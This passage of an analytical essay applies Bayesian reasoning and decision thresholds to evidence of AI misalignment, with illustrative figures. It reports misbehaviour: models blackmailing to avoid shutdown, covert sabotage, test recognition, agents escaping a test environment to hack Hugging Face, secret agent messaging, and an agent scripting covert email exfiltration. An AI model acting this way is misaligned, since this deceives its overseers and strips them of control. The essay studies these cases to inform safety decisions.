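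The researchers had also developed the scenario by testing it repeatedly on a few models, especially Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They warn that a low rate for another model may only mean that they did not find the version that would provoke it. This effect could be large. Suppose that an old and a new model each misbehave in 5% of possible scenarios, and that the scenarios that provoke one are unrelated to those that provoke the other. If researchers search until they find a scenario where the old model misbehaves, the new model has only a 5% chance of misbehaving in it. The new model will look far safer, although the two are equally likely to misbehave overall.

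Repairs can be narrow in the same way. In earlier simulations, models blackmailed users to avoid being shut down, and Anthropic has since reported substantial progress against that behavior. Lynch and colleagues then looked for other failures and found four, including covert sabotage and help with fraud. Their results show that a model that scores well on last year's test can still misbehave in ways the test didn't cover. They don't show that models got worse, because the researchers were searching for failures on purpose.

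Finally, a newer model may be better at recognizing tests, as AISI cautioned about its own comparison of models. Suppose that before testing a successor, we assign a 50% probability that the misalignment has been repaired, 20% that the model is misaligned and can recognize tests, and 30% that it is misaligned and can't. Suppose also that the probabilities of a near-zero failure rate in these three cases are 90%, 80% and 1%. If the model then has a near-zero failure rate, the probability that it was repaired rises to about 73%, and the probability that it is misaligned and can recognize tests rises to about 26%. The total probability of misalignment falls from 50% to about 27%, but nearly all of that now comes from the possibility that the model recognizes tests, which the same test would probably miss.

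Researchers can check for this by comparing a model's behavior in runs where it writes that it suspects a test with its behavior in runs where it does not. Gemini 3.1 Pro covertly sabotaged the experiment in 7 of the 12 runs where it wrote this (58%) and in 4 of the other 8 (50%). Researchers would need hundreds of runs of each kind to tell whether a difference that small is real. Even then, they would know only about the suspicions that the model wrote down.

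## Deciding in advance how much evidence is enough

How much evidence of misalignment is enough depends on the choice being made. A developer that puts the probability of misalignment at 10% might reasonably add monitoring but refuse to halt all its training. Evidence is decisive if it settles a stated choice for people who began with different priors.

### A threshold for each choice

A precaution is worth taking when

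**probability × loss × share of the loss averted > cost**

Here the probability is the chance that the system is misaligned, and the loss is the average damage a misaligned system would do without the precaution. Suppose the precaution costs 1, the loss is 50, and the precaution would avert half of that loss. The precaution is then worth taking if the probability times 25 is greater than 1, that is, if the probability is above 4%.

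The table applies the rule to three choices and shows the likelihood ratios a skeptic and a worrier would need to reach each threshold. All the figures are illustrative, and each precaution prevents half of a loss of 50.

| Precaution | Cost | Threshold | Ratio needed from a 1% prior | Ratio needed from a 10% prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra monitoring | 0.1 | 0.4% | None | None |
| Delaying a release | 1 | 4% | 4.1 | None |
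| A long halt to training | 10 | 40% | 66 | 6 |

Both people should already want the monitoring. One experiment with a ratio of 8, like the worked example of resampling, would be enough for both to want the delay too. About 15 independent failures with a ratio of 1.1 each would also be enough, if runs without failure did not cancel them out. The halt needs much stronger evidence. The ratio of about 60 from the comparison of Mythos 5 with Opus 5 in AISI's scenarios would raise the skeptic's probability only to 38%, just short of the threshold.

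Reassuring evidence can also change a decision. The worrier should stop supporting the delay once the ratio falls below 0.375. A record with no visible failures would bring it that low if misalignment would be expected to cause about one by then, since e^(−1) is about 0.37.

Waiting for more evidence can raise the threshold for acting. *Radical Optionality* argues that governments need years to build the capacity to govern transformative AI, so society can't wait until it exists to start. Suppose the precaution that costs 1 would avert half the loss if people started now but only a tenth if they started later. The probability of misalignment needed to justify it would rise from 4% to 20%. Someone who waits could become more convinced of the danger while the case for this precaution got weaker.

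### Objections to a low threshold

The threshold depends heavily on the size of the loss, which nobody can measure. With a loss of 5, the threshold for the delay is 40%, and with a loss of 500 it is 0.4%, so someone who assumes a large enough loss can justify almost any precaution.

The probabilities are just as disputed. *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI will cause human extinction within a decade at more than 10%. Carlsmith quotes the skeptic David Thorstad's estimate of one in five million for an AI catastrophe. The two figures concern somewhat different outcomes and periods, but that can hardly explain a gap this large. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argued in a 2024 essay that such probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy and make speculation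 look more precise than it is.

This is a good reason to distrust a precise threshold, but a developer that doesn't write one down still has to make the judgment. If it releases a model without delay, it is acting as if the probability of misalignment were too low to justify a delay. The rule is most useful when it gives the same answer for every loss that people find plausible. For losses from 5 to 500, the threshold for extra monitoring never exceeds 4%, so someone who puts the probability at 10% should support monitoring across the whole range. The threshold for the halt ranges from 4% to more than 100%, so people who disagree about the loss will disagree about the halt whatever the evidence.

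Precautions also carry risks. The Berkman Klein Center's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) describes a later essay by Narayanan and Kapoor on the downsides of such intervention. If side effects add 2 to the harm from the delay, the threshold for delaying rises from 4% to 12%. A precaution might even make the loss more likely. The New Indian Express' *Why India must have a plan to play with AI fire* mentions the argument that a lab that pauses gives the advantage to a rival. If the rival is less careful, the pause may prevent nothing, and then no evidence of misalignment could justify it. This objection is much weaker against better isolation of test environments, which gives rivals little advantage.

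A low threshold can lead to many false alarms. At exactly 4%, 24 of every 25 precautions would turn out to be unnecessary, and the public might stop listening before the one that was needed. In the example, though, that one would avert a loss of 25, enough to make up for the burden of all 25 precautions. The threshold also applies to the probability given all the evidence, so another failure of a familiar kind need not trigger a new response.

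Graded responses can further reduce false alarms. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk*, written before the incidents of summer 2026, proposes five warning levels. At level 0, nobody has observed indicators of lost control in research, testing or production. The institute says in a *Q&A* about the framework that explicit levels help policymakers identify when to pause and respond in proportion.

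### Alarm that people can predict

Carlsmith's essay *Predictable updating about AI risk* describes a recurring pattern in which a new AI model impresses people, and many who had not worried about an AI catastrophe become much more worried. He argues that anyone who expected a model that good should have been worried already. This follows from conservation of expected evidence.

Suppose a user puts the probability that AI agents are dangerously misaligned at 5%. She also thinks there is a 40% chance that an agent will break into a hospital's network next year, and that this would raise her probability to 30%. Her present probability should equal the average of her possible later probabilities, weighted by how likely each one is. The break-in alone contributes 0.4 × 0.3, or 12%, to that average, so her estimates are inconsistent. To fix this, she has to raise her present probability, lower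 her estimate of the chance of a break-in, or plan to change her mind less if one happens.

The same rule limits how much more alarmed anyone can expect to become. A person now at 10% can assign at most a 20% chance to ever reaching 50%. Suppose this person would stop looking at evidence on first reaching 50%, and the chance of that is q. This outcome contributes 0.5q to the average of their possible final probabilities, which must equal 10%. The other outcomes can't contribute less than zero, so 0.5q can't exceed 10%, and q can't exceed 20%. In general, the chance that a probability will ever grow to x times its present size is at most 1/x. Likewise, a pessimist who is 99.99% sure of disaster can assign at most a 1% chance to ever falling to 99%, because that would multiply their probability of no disaster by 100.

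The more someone expected an event, the less it can raise their belief that AI is misaligned. The event can multiply that probability by at most one divided by the chance they gave the event beforehand. Someone who was 90% sure that AI agents would soon hack a company during a test could go from 10% to at most 11.1% confidence in misalignment when it happened. Scott Alexander takes a similar position in Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*. He argues that the attack was a natural result of two known facts: AI systems had been cheating on tests for years and had recently become expert hackers. He complains that some people dismiss an event as speculative until it occurs.

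Carlsmith made this mistake himself. In 2021 he put the probability of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI by 2070 at 5%, and the probability that sufficiently advanced AI agents would exist by then at 65%, which implies a risk of about 8% if the agents exist. He then realized that he would be much more frightened than an 8% risk implies if he actually faced such machines, and he soon more than doubled his estimate. He thinks gut feelings respond poorly to dangers people know only in the abstract.

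People who expect to feel alarmed later should raise their estimate now only if they would trust that alarm. Carlsmith gives the example of someone with a phobia of flying, who knows that a crash will feel likely once the plane takes off but shouldn't raise their estimate of a crash beforehand. He also warns against using these limits to defend an old estimate. Someone who moves from 0.1% to 10% may have been wrong before, and it is better to admit the error than to stay near 0.1% to be consistent.

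Some people can still reasonably expect to become more worried before they become less worried. Carlsmith uses an example from the researcher Katja Grace, in which a boat is heading down a river with an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there is no waterfall, there will be a sign saying so after one mile. A waterfall has a 10% chance of being big enough to kill the passengers, so their risk of death is now 8%. After a mile, there is an 80% chance that they will see no sign and the risk will rise to 10%, and a 20% chance that they will see the sign and the risk will drop to zero, so the average is still 8%. If there is a waterfall, they will probably find that it is small and can then stop worrying.

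Many people think that much stronger AI systems are likely, that disaster from them is unlikely, and that nobody will be able to tell until late whether a system will cause one. These people should become slightly more worried as such systems get closer. The passengers' estimate rises only from 8% to 10%. If it jumped to 50% when no sign appeared, they would need other new evidence to justify the jump, unless they had never really believed the 8%.

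### Evidence that persuades other people

One person can act on a private belief, but a company or government usually needs several people to agree. The evidence then has to be strong enough to convince the most skeptical person whose agreement matters, and it has to be stronger still if that person doesn't trust its source.

Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* argues that evidence from a model's internals alone is unlikely to convince enough people to take strong action. Suppose a tool that reads those internals predicts that an action will have very bad consequences, probably not by accident, but nobody can understand how the action would cause them. According to the essay, this probably wouldn't trigger a strong response, even if the method had extremely strong theoretical and experimental support. The essay concludes that evidence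 has to rest at least partly on behavior that many people can understand.

Two reasonable people can draw very different conclusions from the same alarm if they trust the tool differently. Suppose, for illustration, that the tool raises an alarm for 90% of misaligned models and 1% of well-meaning ones, a likelihood ratio of 90. By Bayes' rule, an engineer who trusts the tool and thinks there is a 10% chance that the model is misaligned goes to 91% after an alarm. An official also starts at 10%, but thinks there is an even chance that the tool is useless and raises alarms half the time for any model. For the official, the probability of an alarm is 0.70 if the model is misaligned and 0.255 if it isn't. That ratio is about 2.7, so the official goes to only 23%.

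Redwood Research allows for several exceptions. Readings of a model's internals could persuade people if they also predicted its behavior. The readings could also help investigators find an input on which the model does something plainly terrible, although enough searching might make any model look misaligned. A company could commit beforehand, perhaps in a legally binding contract, to act when a detector goes off. Staff who trust the detector could tighten their own safeguards without convincing anyone else. A reader responded that interpretability researchers should learn to explain their findings better. Better explanations would help people who don't understand the tool, but the official in the example understands it and doubts that it works.

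The events of 2026 mostly fit Redwood Research's argument. Anthropic changed its interpretation of the Claude incidents largely because of what the models did and said in its experiments, and readings of their activations had little influence. Alexander's essay describes a partial counterexample, in which Claude Mythos came across the answers to a test and a tool that translates activations into text showed the model planning to cover its tracks. Alexander considers this proof that an AI can know it is breaking the rules and continue anyway. "Proof" is too strong, because such tools sometimes produce false descriptions. He also found the tool's output persuasive as an explanation of something the model had visibly done, a use that Redwood Research allows for.

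Behavior can also be hard to understand. The agents that attacked Hugging Face left more than 70,000 messages and files, which the essayist Rao describes as too much for the human investigators. So readers have to trust a summary, much as they would have to trust a tool that interprets activations.

Evidence can also persuade people without being strong evidence of misalignment. In a forum discussion of AI warnings, one participant suggested that catching a model copying its own weights (the numbers that make it up) out of a company would be warning enough. Another thought that national security officials might conclude only that something odd had happened and the company had fixed it, and that they would worry more about an AI that could design new weapons of mass destruction or find software flaws that impressed intelligence agencies. But a well-meaning AI could also do these things if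 asked, so evidence that an AI can do them may have a likelihood ratio near 1. *What Makes a Warning Shot?* notes that little about the Hugging Face attack was new and asks why it made such an impression. If little was new, the attack's effect on the public is a poor measure of its likelihood ratio.

### Tests written down in advance

After a failure, people can usually find an excuse or a sinister motive, depending on whether they are defending the AI or worried about it. They have less freedom to do this if they wrote down beforehand what would count as evidence. A participant in the same discussion observed that American officials take notice when one intelligence briefing lists the signs of a danger and another, six months later, reports that some have appeared.

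A forum exchange about responsible scaling policies, which commit AI companies to safeguards as their models become more capable, shows how hard it is to write such a list. One participant was confident that plenty of evidence of misaligned AI would appear within a few years, and asked what the other would do about it. Someone then asked for a version of this claim that people could make predictions on. The proposed test was whether, before any AI escapes or takes over, people will catch one in production clearly and seriously trying to do something egregiously bad, such as escaping or creating bioweapons. Cases where someone had prompted or trained the AI to do it would not count. Another participant expected no such case as long as nobody had given the AI a goal such as maximizing profit, which might lead it to nasty subgoals.

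This was an improvement, but people could still argue about whether the Hugging Face attack met the test. A worried observer could say that the agents seriously tried to escape, because they broke out of their isolated environment. A skeptic could reply that they were in an internal evaluation, not in production, that OpenAI had given them a hacking task, and that they broke out to get answers, not to gain freedom. The participants also hadn't agreed on a likelihood ratio, so even a clear result wouldn't have settled how much each should change their mind.

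The next table gives an example of a fuller version, with illustrative figures. It compares the hypothesis that current agents have goals beyond the task with the hypothesis that they don't.

| Public report within a year | Probability with such goals | Probability without them | Ratio if it happens | Ratio if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent breaks out of a test to cheat | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 0.5 |
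| An agent resists shutdown after its task is finished | 0.3 | 0.02 | 15 | 0.71 |
| An agent copies its weights to an outside server for no assigned purpose | 0.1 | 0.001 | 100 | 0.90 |

A person who has accepted the second row can't later dismiss resistance to shutdown by saying that a confused agent might have done it, because the 0.02 already includes that possibility. Accepting the first row likewise means not treating a breakout as proof of secret aims.

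Suppose the breakout happens and the other two events don't. If the events are independent under each hypothesis, the combined likelihood ratio is about 0.72, and the probability of goals beyond the task falls from 10% to about 7.4%. It falls despite the alarming breakout because the breakout was likely under both hypotheses and the more informative events did not occur. The same breakout could be good evidence of task-bound misalignment, which would need its own rows in the table.

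Researchers also need to decide in advance what would count against an innocent explanation. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* describes a case that OpenAI disclosed on November 18, 2026. After its context was reset, an agent wrote scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorized recipient, though it never ran them. OpenAI suspected that the cause was training meant to help models resist prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in material the model reads. If so, versions of the model without that training should write such scripts much less often. Recording the expected difference before running the comparison makes it harder for researchers to keep the explanation if the difference doesn't appear.

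Tests written in advance can miss dangers nobody thought of, and developers may train a model to avoid the listed acts without changing the disposition behind them. The tests also depend on people noticing an event and knowing that it matters. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team saw an agent using an unauthorized message board and cases of forbidden internet access in late May. The leaders who responded to a related security incident on July 5 didn't know about the board or understand what the communication meant. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity evaluations, and the attack on Hugging Face followed within days. A rule to stop the run after any message between supposedly isolated agents might have prevented the attack, though such a rule is much easier to write in hindsight.

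Detection still seems weak. Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that labs quickly locked down their systems after the summer, but that the ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace with what AI can do. If observers would miss half of the listed events, a lack of reports should reassure them less than the table's last column suggests.

### How people read the incidents of 2026

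People who agree that the Hugging Face attack was a "warning shot" can disagree about what it warned of. OpenAI called it a warning shot for itself and for the world, meaning that capable agents without proper safeguards can now get around technical controls and take dangerous actions that no human directed. A month earlier, Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) had used the phrase for a warning to the people who defend computer networks. 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* goes further than both and says that we are losing control of AI agents.

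Many people who disagree about the word "rogue" describe the cause in much the same way. The New Daily (2026) quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Institute as saying that the model hacked a company because it wanted to do well on an exam, and that "the AI itself was the attacker". In Homeland Security Newswire's *The ‘War Games’ Problem*, a scholar of technology law says that agents don't go rogue, and that software will try everything to reach its goal if nobody specifies the limits. Raghavan and Schneier (2026), in *AIs as Modern Genies*, compare such agents to genies that complete their tasks in harmful ways. Some people say the AI only did what it was told, and Alexander replies that misalignment was always going to work like this. Most of these accounts fit task-bound misalignment, so the dispute is largely about what to call it.

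The scholar's account also contains an innocent explanation, that nobody told the agents where to stop. Reasoning published by OpenAI counts against it. One agent wrote that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" and could be risky, then added "Yet goal solution". An agent that didn't know the limits would be less likely to write this. Other explanations barely affect the ratio. Newport, in *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?*, calls the cause relatively mundane, because an agent is just a program that repeatedly gets its next action from a language model and carries it out. That is true of both well-meaning and misaligned agents. Recorded Future's *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure* emphasizes that the operators didn't monitor the agents well enough, which helps explain how far the attack got but not why the agents began it.

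People disagree more about the likelihood ratio when the question is whether humans can keep control of AI. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told a conference in November that significant loss-of-control events were already happening, and pointed out that the agents had also taken over a large part of OpenAI's own computing infrastructure. According to the Indian Express, Narayanan and Kapoor now concede that companies implemented basic controls less well than the two had expected and that agents have become better at exploiting weak environments. They don't accept that humans are losing control, because the agents were still pursuing assigned tasks and people could intervene. On their reading, weak controls would have failed whether or not strong ones would hold, so the attack's likelihood ratio on this question is near 1.

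Their priors differ as well. *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, treats AI as a tool that people can keep control of without drastic policy interventions. Someone who shares Hubinger's estimate has a very different prior. Micah Carroll of OpenAI, quoted in *OpenAI Model Hacks Into HuggingFace During Cybersecurity Evaluation*, said that if the attack didn't convince people that misalignment would be a key concern, he didn't know what would. A skeptic with a low enough prior could accept his likelihood ratio and still not be convinced.

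The consequences of a wrong decision explain much of the remaining disagreement. Suppose the skeptic, who starts at 1%, and the worrier, who starts at 10%, agree that the year's incidents have a combined likelihood ratio of 8. Their probabilities of misalignment rise to 7.5% and 47%. Both should now support the precaution with a threshold of 4%, but only the worrier should support the one with a threshold of 40%.

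OpenAI promised more isolated test environments and more computing power for monitoring. Narayanan and Kapoor also want stronger safeguards, and want companies to be liable for harm their agents cause. In Congress, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran proposed a bill that would require AI companies to be able to turn off their systems quickly. Another bill would require safety cases, incident reports and audits. Alexander cautions that it may be too soon to credit the attack for this activity in Congress.

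Slowing AI development is far more expensive, and here people disagree. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) rejects the language of rogue agents but reports that increasingly concerned researchers want a slowdown. Franzen worries less about AI killing everyone than about people using it to oppress and kill others, so he would presumably rather spend money and effort on the second danger. The burdens and benefits also fall on different people. Petra Molnar, a lawyer and anthropologist quoted by The Indian Express, argues that companies call AI autonomous when a harm is spectacular and a mere tool when the harm is mundane, and that both descriptions shift responsibility away from them.

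The Indian Express argues that weak containment calls for better security and badly specified objectives call for better alignment, while the case for slowing development becomes much stronger only if AI systems begin to defeat serious attempts to control them. The attack in July was a poor test of that last condition because the controls were weak. If developers now strengthen them as promised, another breakout would be stronger evidence, since weak containment would be a less likely explanation.
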